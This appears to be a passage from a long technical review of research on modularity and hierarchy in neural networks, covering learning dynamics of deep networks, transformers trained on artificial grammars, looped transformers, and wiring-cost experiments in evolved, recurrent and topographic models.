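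The levels come from a scheme inspired by Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning goals used in education, so their number and order were settled before anyone looked at the model. Sun and colleagues tested whether the parcels on each level resemble that level's description more than the other descriptions. They mostly did, but people had already assigned the abilities to levels by meaning. Because the test compares meanings again, it shows that the labels are consistent but doesn't show that the model works in four levels.

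Another experiment trained small Pythia models on artificial reasoning problems. Given the same amount of training data, models also trained to look up or recall single facts became better at combining two facts than models trained only to combine them. This is good evidence that the simpler skill helps a model learn the harder one. It doesn't show that a trained model stores the two skills on separate levels, since one group of neurons could serve both.

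The interventions support the parcels better than the levels. Suppressing the parcels linked to an ability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels. Results that depend on verbal descriptions need more caution, because Heap and colleagues found that latents from networks with random weights can get description scores close to those from trained networks. Building the same map from a network with random weights would show how many parcels still appear.

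### Whether a neuron is a meaningful unit

Counting shared neurons makes sense only if a neuron is a meaningful unit. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Still, a neuron is more likely to be a meaningful unit than an arbitrary direction in the residual stream is. The MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so mixing neurons together changes what the network computes.

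Two recent studies defend the use of neurons as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of the model's behaviour therefore depends on a small number of strong activations, which gives some support to methods that keep only a task's top neurons.

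Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's activity from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. That test covered only strong activations, and some neurons do have several roles.

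A sparse set of interpretable neurons need not form modules, because the neurons could still combine differently for every task. But comparing modes instead of whole neurons would show how much of the 3.0% overlap across domains reflects shared computation. If a neuron has one mode for adding numbers and another for recognising grief, Han and colleagues' method counts it as shared between formal and social reasoning, although the two computations may have nothing in common.

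## Training experiments that vary the data or the architecture

Studying a single trained model can't establish why its neurons form groups or why its layers work in stages, because its data, architecture and training procedure all shaped it together. Comparing it with another existing model seldom identifies the cause, because the two usually differ in several ways at once, as GPT-2 and the larger models in Han and colleagues' study did. A cleaner method is to train two models that differ in only one respect. If a pattern appears in one but not the other across several random starts, that difference between the models must be the cause.

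Most of these experiments use small networks and artificial data, so their results may not carry over to large models. It is also hard to change only one thing at a time, since adding layers of the same width, for example, adds parameters.

### Broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, kept the data fixed and compared a deep network with a shallow one. Both networks receive an item, such as a canary, and learn to predict its properties. The deep one multiplies the input by two weight matrices in turn, and the shallow one uses a single matrix:

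$$\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{y} = W^s x$$

The deep network has no non-linear function between its two matrices, so it can compute only what the shallow one can. Any difference in how they learn therefore comes from depth alone.

A slightly extended version of their example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). A table of ones and zeros can record which items have which properties. A singular value decomposition splits the table into modes, each of which links a pattern across items to a pattern across properties. Each mode's singular value $s$ measures how much of the table that mode accounts for.

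Let $a$ be the strength with which the deep network has learned a mode, and $b$ the same for the shallow network. Both start near zero and end at $s$. If the initial weights are small and the learning steps are small too, the strengths follow

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = s - b$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. In the shallow network, every mode covers the same fraction of its remaining distance in the same time. In the deep network, each matrix can learn a mode only as fast as the other matrix already passes it on. Growth therefore feeds on itself, at a rate proportional to $s$, and the strong modes take off while the weak ones are still close to zero. The time to come within $\epsilon$ of the final value is $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$ in the deep network and $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$ in the shallow one. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, this gives the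 following times in units of $\tau$:

| Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The deep network first learns what all four have in common, then the difference between animals and plants, and last the differences within each group. The shallow network learns all of this at nearly the same time.

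This order causes a temporary error. When the deep network has learned the first two modes but not the third, it predicts 0.5 for a salmon's ability to fly, because it has learned that salmon are animals and that half the animals fly. The error disappears once it learns to separate fish from birds. Saxe and colleagues prove that a shallow network never goes through such a phase. They compare the error to false beliefs that children sometimes hold for a while, such as that worms have bones.

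They then derived the same result for data from a branching tree, in which properties pass down the branches and occasionally change. Broader distinctions have larger singular values in such data, so a deep network learns them earlier. Nava and Wyart's theory of word counts ranks the splits of a taxonomy in much the same way, but it covers only a finished set of vectors, while the learning equations also give the order in which a network learns the splits.

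However, the network learns strong distinctions first, even when they aren't the broadest. Saxe and colleagues constructed data in which mid-level categories, such as birds and fish, differ very sharply, and those distinctions had larger singular values than the broader ones. The network also learned the modes of data with other structures, including categories that cut across each other, so depth doesn't produce a tree where the data have none. This isn't depth ordering either, since every mode passes through the same single hidden layer.

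### Transformers trained on artificial grammars

Transformers are too complicated for exact solutions of this kind, but researchers can still choose the data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers on text from context-free grammars, which build a string by repeatedly replacing symbols with ones that cover shorter spans. Their hardest grammars have seven levels, with one possible symbol at the top and three at each level below. A randomly chosen rule replaces each symbol with two or three from the next level, down to the lowest level, which consists of the tokens 1, 2 and 3. A typical string has a few hundred tokens.

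Because the vocabulary has only three tokens, a short stretch of text reveals little about the tree above it. In one of the grammars, symbol 9 can become "1 2 1" or "1 1", and symbol 8 can become "1 2". The tokens "1 2 1" may be a complete 9, or an 8 followed by the beginning of a 9. This ambiguity avoids a problem with English parse trees, where a word like "the" already reveals much of the parse.

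The main model was the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, and was trained to predict the next token without being given any trees. No string was repeated in training, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising them. After training, a linear probe on the last layer predicted which symbol stood above each token at each level. The probe could combine activations from the whole string, with weights that depended only on position. On the hardest grammar, its accuracy was between 93% and 100%, depending on the level, for a version of the model with relative position information, compared with between 45% and 71% for a random network.

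The random network's scores are well above the 33% expected from guessing among three symbols, but the trained model's are much higher, and only training can explain that gap. At the last token of a phrase (the stretch of tokens that one symbol generates), the probe needed only the activations at that token and its immediate neighbours. That is a sensible place to store the result, because the model has processed the whole phrase by then.

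Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that the model parses by something like dynamic programming, a standard method that solves small stretches of text and combines the solutions. Let $\text{DP}(i,j,a)$ be true if symbol $a$ can generate the tokens from $i+1$ to $j$. If the grammar has a rule that turns $a$ into $b$ followed by $c$, then

$$\text{DP}(k,i,b) \;\text{and}\; \text{DP}(i,j,c) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{DP}(k,j,a)$$

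To complete an $a$ at position $j$, the algorithm has to look up what ended at position $i$. The attention heads do something similar. Most attention depends on the distance between tokens, but when the researchers subtracted the average for each distance, the remaining attention tended to link the end of one phrase to the nearest earlier position where a phrase ended.

This evidence is suggestive but correlational, and Allen-Zhu and Li say themselves that identifying the exact algorithm is nearly impossible, because so many versions of it exist. Another of their experiments makes the connection look weaker. They trained a transformer whose attention is fixed in advance, so that each head always averages over the same number of preceding tokens, whatever those tokens are. Such a model can't look up phrase ends. Yet the probe read the tree from it just as well, at 93% to 100% on the hardest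 grammar. Its predictions were also closer to the true probabilities than those of the standard GPT-2 design, with an average divergence of 0.0011 against 0.0046. The model with relative positions did better still, at 0.0004. Attention to phrase ends may well improve the predictions, but a tree encoding can form without it. (They trained each model only once, so small differences between the models mean little.)

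The training task seems to matter too. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that learns by filling in hidden tokens, reached 78% at the level just below the top of the tree, compared with 94% for the next-token model and 69% for the random network. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually fill in a missing token from the 20 or so around it, without needing the upper levels. DeBERTa also reads text in both directions, so the training task isn't the only difference between it and the next-token model.

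*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs weights with which a deep transformer carries out the same kind of dynamic programming for grammars of fixed depth. This proves that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. The evidence that training finds something similar, at least for these grammars, comes from the probes on trained models.

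### Hierarchical data and three mechanisms

If a grammar in the data produces a tree structure in the activations, it may also produce mechanisms that look unrelated to grammar. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) make this claim about three such mechanisms in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*.

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Barack Obama" occurred earlier and "Barack" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "Obama", which makes the model more likely to repeat it. A function vector is a summary of a task, taken from the model's activity on a prompt with several examples, such as words paired with their opposites. Researchers add the vector to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples. If the model then produces the opposite of a new word, the vector has transferred the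 task. The Hydra effect is the tendency of later components to compensate for one that researchers have ablated.

In the smaller of their two experiments, Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers on artificial sequences. The two models in each pair had the same random initialization and differed only in their training data. In the hierarchical data, one hidden state holds for the entire sequence and influences a second hidden state in each of 16 segments, which in turn influences the tokens. The flat data lack this structure. Induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect between individual heads all developed with the hierarchical data and stayed near zero with the flat data. The differences were large, at 1.8 to 4.5 standard deviations. When the researchers ablated whole layers instead of heads, the difference in the Hydra effect was not statistically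 significant after correction for the number of tests.

The other experiment used models of 17 million parameters and more realistic data. One model learned from documents generated by a grammar, which builds each document out of sections, paragraphs and sentences and gives it its own set of common words. The other learned from sequences in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. The second model developed no induction heads. In the first, they appeared suddenly after about 6,000 training steps, at the same time as function vectors. They developed much as they did in OLMo-1B, a model trained on ordinary text.

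Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy is absolutely necessary for the three mechanisms. The comparison doesn't support so strong a claim, because the flat data also give the model no reason to use distant context. If nothing beyond the last few tokens helps to predict the next one, an induction head is useless, and training is unlikely to produce it. The mechanisms may need only information that recurs over long distances, whether or not it is nested. The paper's derivation of the Hydra effect also suggests this. It requires only one hidden state shared by many segments, each providing independent evidence about that state, so that several heads can estimate it and partly replace each other.

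The missing control is data that has no hierarchy but in which early tokens still help predict much later ones. One could generate each sequence from its own random table of which token tends to follow which, with no phrases or sections. If induction heads formed on this data too, repetition rather than hierarchy would explain them.

The Hydra results in the larger models need particular caution. They rely on ablating whole layers, the measure that gave the weak result in the small models. An earlier version of the paper defines this measure as the correct token's score before ablation minus its score afterwards, and counts a positive value as the Hydra effect. But a positive value means the score dropped and the next layer did not make up for the loss, so it seems to show dependence on the ablated layer rather than compensation.

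Rohweder and colleagues also applied Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to the model trained on the grammar. It recovered about 90% of the links in the parse trees from layers 5 to 10 of 16, and fewer from earlier and later layers. This resembles the peak in the middle layers of BERT. However, the sentences are simple. Each has a subject, a verb and an object, and some are joined to another such sentence by a connecting word. A probe could get many of the links right from each word's type and position.

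### Tree rules and linear rules

When a grammar generates the training data, a model can predict them well only by learning that grammar. A more delicate test uses data that fit two rules equally well, one based on the sentence's tree structure and one on word order. Suppose a model is trained to turn statements into questions, and all its examples are like "The dog will run", which becomes "Will the dog run?". It could learn to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which requires identifying the main clause, or to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. The two rules give the same result for these examples but different results for a sentence like "The dog that can bark will run". The tree rule gives "Will the dog that can bark run?", and the word-order rule gives "Can the dog that bark will run?".

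McCoy and colleagues introduced this test for neural networks in 2018, according to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024). They used recurrent networks, which read one word after another, and found that adding attention made their behaviour more tree-like. In 2020 they reported that networks with a tree built into the architecture consistently learned the tree rule. Several groups then tested ordinary transformers, which have no built-in tree, and concluded that they tend to follow the linear rule or fail the tests entirely.

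Those groups seem to have stopped training too early. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reports that transformers do learn the tree rule, but long after their performance on ordinary test sentences has stopped improving, which is when researchers usually end training. The paper calls this late change "structural grokking", after grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples.

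The training objective also matters. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compares five objectives on five datasets. Only language modelling, in which the model predicts every token of the text, led to strong tree-like generalisation on all five datasets. A plausible reason is that predicting the entire sentence gives a model far more practice with its structure than producing only the answer.

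The same study also searched the trained models for subnetworks that follow one of the two rules. It found both kinds, and they coexisted throughout training even when the model as a whole clearly followed one rule. A subnetwork that performs a task therefore need not be the one that determines the model's behaviour, which matters for anyone who looks for modules by switching off parts of a network. The search probably didn't create these subnetworks. When the researchers added training examples that only the tree rule fits, different subnetworks disappeared, which would be surprising if the method could extract any rule from any network.

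As an explanation, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* proposes that transformers choose the rule that a Bayesian learner would choose. Such a learner rates a grammar $G$ by its probability given the training text $D$:

$$P(G \mid D) \propto P(D \mid G)\,P(G)$$

The first factor is high if the grammar predicts the text well, and the second is usually higher for simpler grammars. A grammar with nested phrases can describe varied sentences with a few reusable rules, while a linear grammar, which is based on word order, may need a separate rule for every pattern. The transformers learned the tree rule on the datasets where the nested grammar has the higher probability, but not on those where the linear grammar does. This is a correlation over a small number of datasets, but it includes a case where the models fail as the theory predicts.

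*Sometimes I am a Tree* also emphasises the role of the data, and describes the resulting preference for trees as unstable. It notes that earlier studies had looked for the cause in the architecture or the objective. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that transformers have a built-in preference for or against trees, because the same architecture can follow either rule depending on its training data, its objective and how long it trains.

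### Depth

The architecture can still encourage or hinder a tree rule. In two of the datasets in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, models of intermediate depth generalised better than shallower or deeper ones. A measure of how closely a model's computation follows a tree also peaked at the best depth. Weight size and attention sparsity kept rising with depth, so neither explains why the deeper models generalised worse.

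Hierarchy declines in deeper models, which suggests that extra layers make some other solution easier to learn. If each layer simply added a level of hierarchy, more depth shouldn't reduce it. But the deeper models also have more parameters, and either change could be responsible. Csordás and colleagues cite another study in which added depth did not help models combine familiar parts in new ways. They also compared layers at the same relative depth in a shallow and a deep Qwen model, but both were already trained, so the comparison can't show what depth causes.

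### Reusing the same layers

In a standard transformer, each further step of computation adds a new layer with its own weights. A looped transformer sends the stream through the same layers several times, so it can add steps without adding weights. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes this as a difference between computational depth and parameter depth. Two layers looped eight times give 16 steps but only two sets of weights. The model can loop over the entire stack, or repeat each layer several times before moving on to the next.

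In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined whether the stages of standard models also appear in looped ones. Their four models each repeat a block of several layers. Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters, loops its entire stack. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama have a few ordinary layers before and after the loop, and feed the original input back in on every pass (called input injection).

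To follow the stages, they measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. For the token at position $i$, the measure is

$$m_i = \frac{H(A_i)}{\log i}$$

where $H(A_i)$ is the entropy of the attention that the token gives to itself and the tokens before it. The layer's mixing score is the average of $m_i$ over all tokens except the first. A head that looks at a single token gets 0, and one that looks equally at all available tokens gets 1. If token 16 divides its attention equally between two tokens, $m_{16}$ is $\log 2/\log 16$, or 0.25. The researchers also trained probes to pick the answers to multiple-choice questions and applied the logit lens at every step.

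In three of the four models, each pass through the loop repeated stages known from standard models. Ouro was trained as a looped model from the start, yet its attention rose and fell within a loop much as it does across the layers of a Llama model. Parcae provides the best comparison, because Blayney and colleagues had a control version with the same number of parameters that passed through its layers only once. The two versions had similar profiles. In the converted Llama, the loop repeated only the middle stages, while the layers before and after it handled the first and last ones. This model is less informative because it began with the weights of an ordinary Llama and may have kept that model's stages.

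The other measures broadly agreed. Probes did best in the middle of a loop, and the logit lens came closest to the right answer near the end. Ouro has no separate final layers to turn its results into words, so it prepares an answer on every pass. In later passes, its first few layers moved the residual stream away from that answer before the middle layers continued.

A model therefore doesn't need separate weights for every step to develop stages. The result also counts against the idea that a layer behaves like an early layer just because little has happened to the stream before it. In Ouro's second pass, the first layer receives a stream that every layer has already processed, and it still does what early layers do. But the layers within a loop have different weights, and each has its own part of the cycle, so experiments on these models can't show whether a single repeated layer could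 go through several stages.

Part of the repetition is automatic. In most of these models, the stream settles into a fixed cycle, and a layer that receives nearly the same input on every pass has to produce nearly the same attention. The steps within such a cycle can still differ. Suppose the first layer turns $x$ into $x/2 + 2$ and the second turns it into $x/2$. Starting from 0, the values are 2 and 1, then 2.5 and 1.25, then 2.625 and 1.3125, approaching 8/3 after the first layer and 4/3 after the second. Once the values settle, a complete pass changes nothing, although each layer still changes the value it receives. The tenth pass is therefore expected to look like the ninth. The more informative finding is that, in Ouro and Parcae, the profile within one pass resembles that of a standard model.

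The settling itself comes largely from the architecture. Blayney and colleagues also ran randomly initialised models with 12 layers, and most designs converged if they had input injection and none did without it. Leaving aside the non-linear part, one pass changes the stream as

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,e$$

where $e$ is the original input. The stream converges only if repeated multiplication by $A$ makes vectors shrink, which requires the spectral radius of $A$ (the size of its largest eigenvalue) to be below 1. Without input injection, $A$ is the identity matrix, with a spectral radius of exactly 1. In the converted Llama, it was 0.48 after training.

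Huginn, the exception among the four, shows that a design choice can remove the usual stages. Its attention profile didn't resemble that of any standard model Blayney and colleagues knew of. Unlike most transformers, Huginn rescales the residual stream itself at every layer. The researchers think this suppresses massive activations, a few extremely large values that normally cause the changes in attention. In support of this, ablating the MLP that produces those values also made a model's stages depart from the usual ones. The probes' accuracy still rose over Huginn's first ten or so passes before levelling off, so it evidently makes progress without the usual stages, at least as far as attention shows them.

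Blayney and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment that varied little besides the stability of the loop. They trained small versions of Parcae, in which a single number sets the spectral radius, with up to 16 passes, and then ran them for up to 128. With a radius of 0.25, the stages stayed as they were at the sixteenth pass, and the model predicted text equally well. With a radius of 1, the stream kept growing, the stages drifted, and predictions got worse. Ouro, which doesn't settle into a cycle either, drifted similarly when run for more passes than it was trained with. The weights are the same on every pass, so what a layer does also depends on the stream that reaches it, and the layer keeps its role only while that stream resembles the ones it was trained on.

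## Physical costs: wiring length, energy and sparsity

Researchers can vary how heavily a network is penalised for its connections and activity, as well as its data and architecture. Neuroscientists have long suspected that similar constraints explain the modules in brains. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) points out that an animal has to build and maintain each connection and spend energy to send signals along it, and that the signals take time to arrive. The construction, maintenance, energy and delay all increase with the number and length of the connections. Placing neurons that exchange many signals close together, with few long connections between groups, therefore reduces all four.

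Neural activity also takes a lot of energy, roughly 20% of the human body's total by an estimate that Han and colleagues cite. A brain saves energy if few of its neurons are active at any moment. It can achieve this by giving each kind of task its own neurons, or by having all the tasks share the same small group. Suppose a brain has 1,000 neurons and four kinds of task. A quarter of the brain is active at a time whether each kind uses its own 250 neurons or all four use the same 250, and in the second case the brain could do without the other 750. The need to save energy therefore explains sparse activity, but it explains specialisation only if something also stops the tasks from sharing the same few neurons.

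Neither cost applies to an ordinary transformer. Its neurons have no positions, so its connections have no length. The computer calculates every neuron's activation for every token, even when the result is zero.

### Evolved networks with a price on connections

Clune and colleagues simulated the evolution of small networks that see eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The networks had to tell whether both sides contained an object, meaning one of several patterns. They reproduced with random mutations for 25,000 generations. In one treatment, selection depended only on correct answers. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost,

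$$\text{cost} = \sum_{(i,j)} d_{ij}^2$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the length of the connection between nodes $i$ and $j$, with the inner nodes placed wherever they make the sum smallest. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time.

Modularity, $Q$, is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected in a random network, using the division into modules that makes this difference largest. If 80% of connections fall inside modules and 50% would be expected by chance, $Q$ is 0.3. The evolved networks had a $Q$ of 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it.

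Some of that difference is unrelated to the task. Randomly generated networks, which solve no task, also tend to be more modular when their wiring cost is lower. The cost also raised $Q$, though by less, on a task without separate parts (detecting whether any four pixels are on). A high $Q$ can therefore be a by-product of sparse, short wiring. The match between the modules and the task is more convincing, with the left and right pixels in different modules in 56% of trials with the cost and in none without it.

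The penalty on connection length also helped the networks adapt. When the question changed to whether either side contained an object, networks evolved with the penalty solved the new task in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks evolved without it. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results.

Modules can also arise without a connection cost, even in this system. Earlier studies had produced them by switching repeatedly between tasks that share sub-problems. Clune and colleagues found that such switching, at its most effective, led to about as much modularity as the connection cost did. A language model's training text also switches constantly between tasks with common parts, so language models may develop modules in the same way.

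*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the same cost also produces hierarchy. Networks could solve its main task, which was nested, by checking whether both inputs in each adjacent pair are 1, then whether exactly one of two neighbouring pairs passes, and finally whether both halves pass. Networks evolved with the cost scored significantly higher on hierarchy and solved significantly more of these sub-problems. Those evolved without it tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer.

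Hierarchical networks also tended to be modular, so Mengistu and colleagues added a treatment that selected for low connection cost and against modularity. The resulting networks were no more modular than those evolved without a connection cost, but they were more hierarchical and solved more sub-problems.

That would be impossible if hierarchy meant modules inside modules, as it does for Simon. The study instead measured how much of the network each node can reach along its outgoing connections, counting nearby nodes for more. A network scores high when a few nodes reach much more than the rest. This can happen without any modules, and random networks with few connections usually score high. The number of sub-problems solved is better evidence, because it depends on what the nodes compute. But all the tasks were nested, so the study can't show whether a cost would produce hierarchy where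 the task has none.

### Recurrent networks placed in space

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) brought wiring costs into ordinary training in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, extended the experiments. They placed 100 neurons at regular intervals in a box, five by five by four, and trained the network with the loss

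$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_{ij} |W_{ij}|\,D_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between them. $C_{ij}$ is their communicability, which measures how easily signals pass between them along all direct and indirect routes, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Opposite corners of the box are 6.4 times as far apart as neighbours, so a connection between corners has 6.4 times the penalty of one between neighbours with the same weight and communicability. The baseline networks had a penalty only on the total weight, $\sum |W_{ij}|$.

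When trained to remember a goal and later choose the option closer to it, the spatial networks became more modular than the baseline networks. Sheeran and colleagues found the same with networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, trained to recognise spoken digits. But the baseline networks also became more modular during training. Their training already penalised weights, so the comparison measures the effect of adding distance and communicability to the penalty, not how modular the networks would become without any penalty.

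Sheeran and colleagues conclude that any network may become modular, and that the spatial cost leads to a particular form of modularity. In the spatial networks, the weight was concentrated in relatively few, mostly short connections. The correlation between a connection's strength and its length was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 near the end, so distance explains only a modest part of the wiring. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes such networks as sparse and modular, with strong performance on their tasks.

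Positions taken from a real brain allow a stricter test. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* trained networks on a cognitive task, and only those with spatial constraints predicted brain activity recorded by fMRI. The predictions depended on the true arrangement of the brain regions, and the smoothness that any spatial layout creates did not fully explain them. The networks came to reflect the brain's geometry early in training, then partly lost it as they learned the task, which suggests that the best wiring for the task was not the shortest.

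These experiments concern modules in the wiring, whereas Han and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that serve the same tasks. Liu, Khona and colleagues show in *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks* that such groups can form without modules in the wiring. Training recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks was enough to produce clusters of neurons with the same function, but the neurons in each cluster were scattered. When the training method also penalised long connections, neurons with similar functions ended up close together and connected to one another.

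### Sharp boundaries from smooth gradients

Modules in a brain may form without pressure to limit wiring, energy use or activity, or to perform a task. Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, studied grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Several properties of these cells change gradually along one axis of their brain region, but the spacing between the firing places increases in jumps. The cells between two jumps form a module.

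Khona and colleagues modelled a strip of neurons that interact with their neighbours, with no training and no cost term. When the width of the interaction increased gradually along the strip, a regular pattern of activity formed, and its spacing also increased gradually. When they added a second local interaction, slightly wider and with the same width everywhere, the strip divided into a few modules with abrupt jumps in spacing between them.

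They call the mechanism peak selection. At each place on the strip, the pattern that grows fastest has the spatial frequency $k$ (the inverse of its spacing) that maximises

$$\tilde{W}^{g}(k) + \tilde{W}^{f}(k)$$

where the two terms are the Fourier transforms of the gradual and the fixed interaction. The fixed interaction contributes narrow, evenly spaced peaks. The gradual one contributes a single broad peak that slides along the strip. Suppose the narrow peaks are at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the broad peak slides from 5 down to 2. The sum is highest at 5 until the broad peak has passed about 4.5, when the maximum jumps to 4. The spacing stays constant between jumps.

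In the simplest case, the spacings should be one fixed length divided by successive whole numbers. Recordings from one animal gave spacings of 38.8, 48.4, 65.0 and 98.4 cm. Dividing 195 cm by 5, 4, 3 and 2 gives 39.0, 48.8, 65.0 and 97.5 cm. Khona and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the ratios between neighbouring spacings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only three ratios and they fitted one free parameter, although they also found good matches in other recordings. The theory also predicts that there may be no gene or cell property that jumps where the spacing does, as Khona explains in MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*.

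A transformer can't form modules this way within a layer, since its neurons have no neighbours and don't act on each other. But the result weakens the inference that modules in brains arise from physical costs. It also makes a sharp boundary between two groups weak evidence that their components differed to begin with.

### Language models with built-in constraints

Some researchers have put comparable constraints into language models. In *TopoLM* (2025), Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues arranged the units of each layer on a two-dimensional grid and added a term to the loss that rewards nearby units for responding alike:

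$$L_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac12\big(1 - \text{corr}(r,\, 1/d)\big)$$

Here $r$ lists the correlation in activity for every pair of units, and $d$ lists the distance between the units in each pair. The term is smallest when the closest units respond most alike. The trained model had patches of units that responded to language and others that responded more strongly to nouns or verbs, much like patches in the brain. A control model trained without the spatial term did not have these patches.

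The loss term rewards patches, so their existence shows that the training worked but reveals little about function. Rearranging the neurons in an ordinary model's MLP, together with their weights, could place similar neurons side by side without changing any output. The kinds of patches that form are more informative, because the loss does not specify categories such as nouns or verbs. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to images and found units that respond to different forms of reasoning. Han and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether these groups of units overlap or whether the model depends on them.

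Weight-sparse transformers are closer to the networks trained with a penalty on each connection. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained them in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in computer code. The remaining circuits were much smaller than those of ordinary models that predict text equally well, and people could follow them step by step.

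The sparsity constraint partly explains the small circuits, because limiting each neuron to a few connections reduces the number of connections in a circuit with the same number of neurons. To count as modules, the circuits would also have to overlap much more between related tasks than between unrelated ones, and they could fail to do so in a sparse model just as in a dense one.

Mixture-of-experts models have the division into groups in their design. Such a model replaces an MLP with several separate networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them:

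$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

$T(x)$ is the set of experts chosen for token vector $x$, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. With 16 experts and one choice per token, each token uses a sixteenth of the expert neurons. Engineers adopted the design mainly because it saves computation, which makes it the closest thing in language models to a constraint on energy use. Training usually includes an extra loss term that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, to keep the model from sending everything to one expert.

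The design fixes the number of experts and how many are active, but not what each one does. An expert could receive an arbitrary mixture of tokens. The specialisation that Zhang and colleagues found in Switch Transformer's experts therefore comes from training, although the boundaries between experts are set by the design.

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), by AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, leaves less of the specialisation to emerge during training. Its model has four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and the researchers used selected training examples to give each expert its role. Han and colleagues report that this preserved the model's reasoning performance and made it easier to interpret and steer. This shows that a language model can work well with brain-like modules, but not that it would form them without this guidance.

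### Whether energy costs are unnecessary

Han and colleagues infer from models without such constraints that functional specialisation doesn't require an energy cost. The inference is sound within limits, and other work supports it. They cite an image-recognition network that learned both faces and objects and separated into two subnetworks by itself. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, also found modules in artificial networks without anatomical constraints, but only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning it varied in only a few independent ways. They also describe a form of modularity that counting shared neurons would miss, in which tasks use perpendicular directions in the activity of the same neurons.

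However, the conclusion applies only to specialisation by function. Brain modules are also compact regions, which a wiring cost could help explain, but a language model has no such regions. Different systems can also reach the same arrangement for different reasons, so energy may still have played a part in the brain, a possibility that Han and colleagues leave open.

The models also aren't free of costs just because they lack an energy term, since weight decay usually charges them for the sum of their squared weights. Suppose a neuron's input weights have length $a$ and its output weights have length $b$, and its function sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ changes nothing, so the neuron's effect depends only on the product $ab$. The cheapest way to get a given effect is $a = b$, because

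$$a^2 + b^2 \ge 2ab$$

Weight decay therefore charges each neuron in proportion to its effect, as the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder does for each latent. (The functions in current language models are more complicated, so this is only approximately true of them.)

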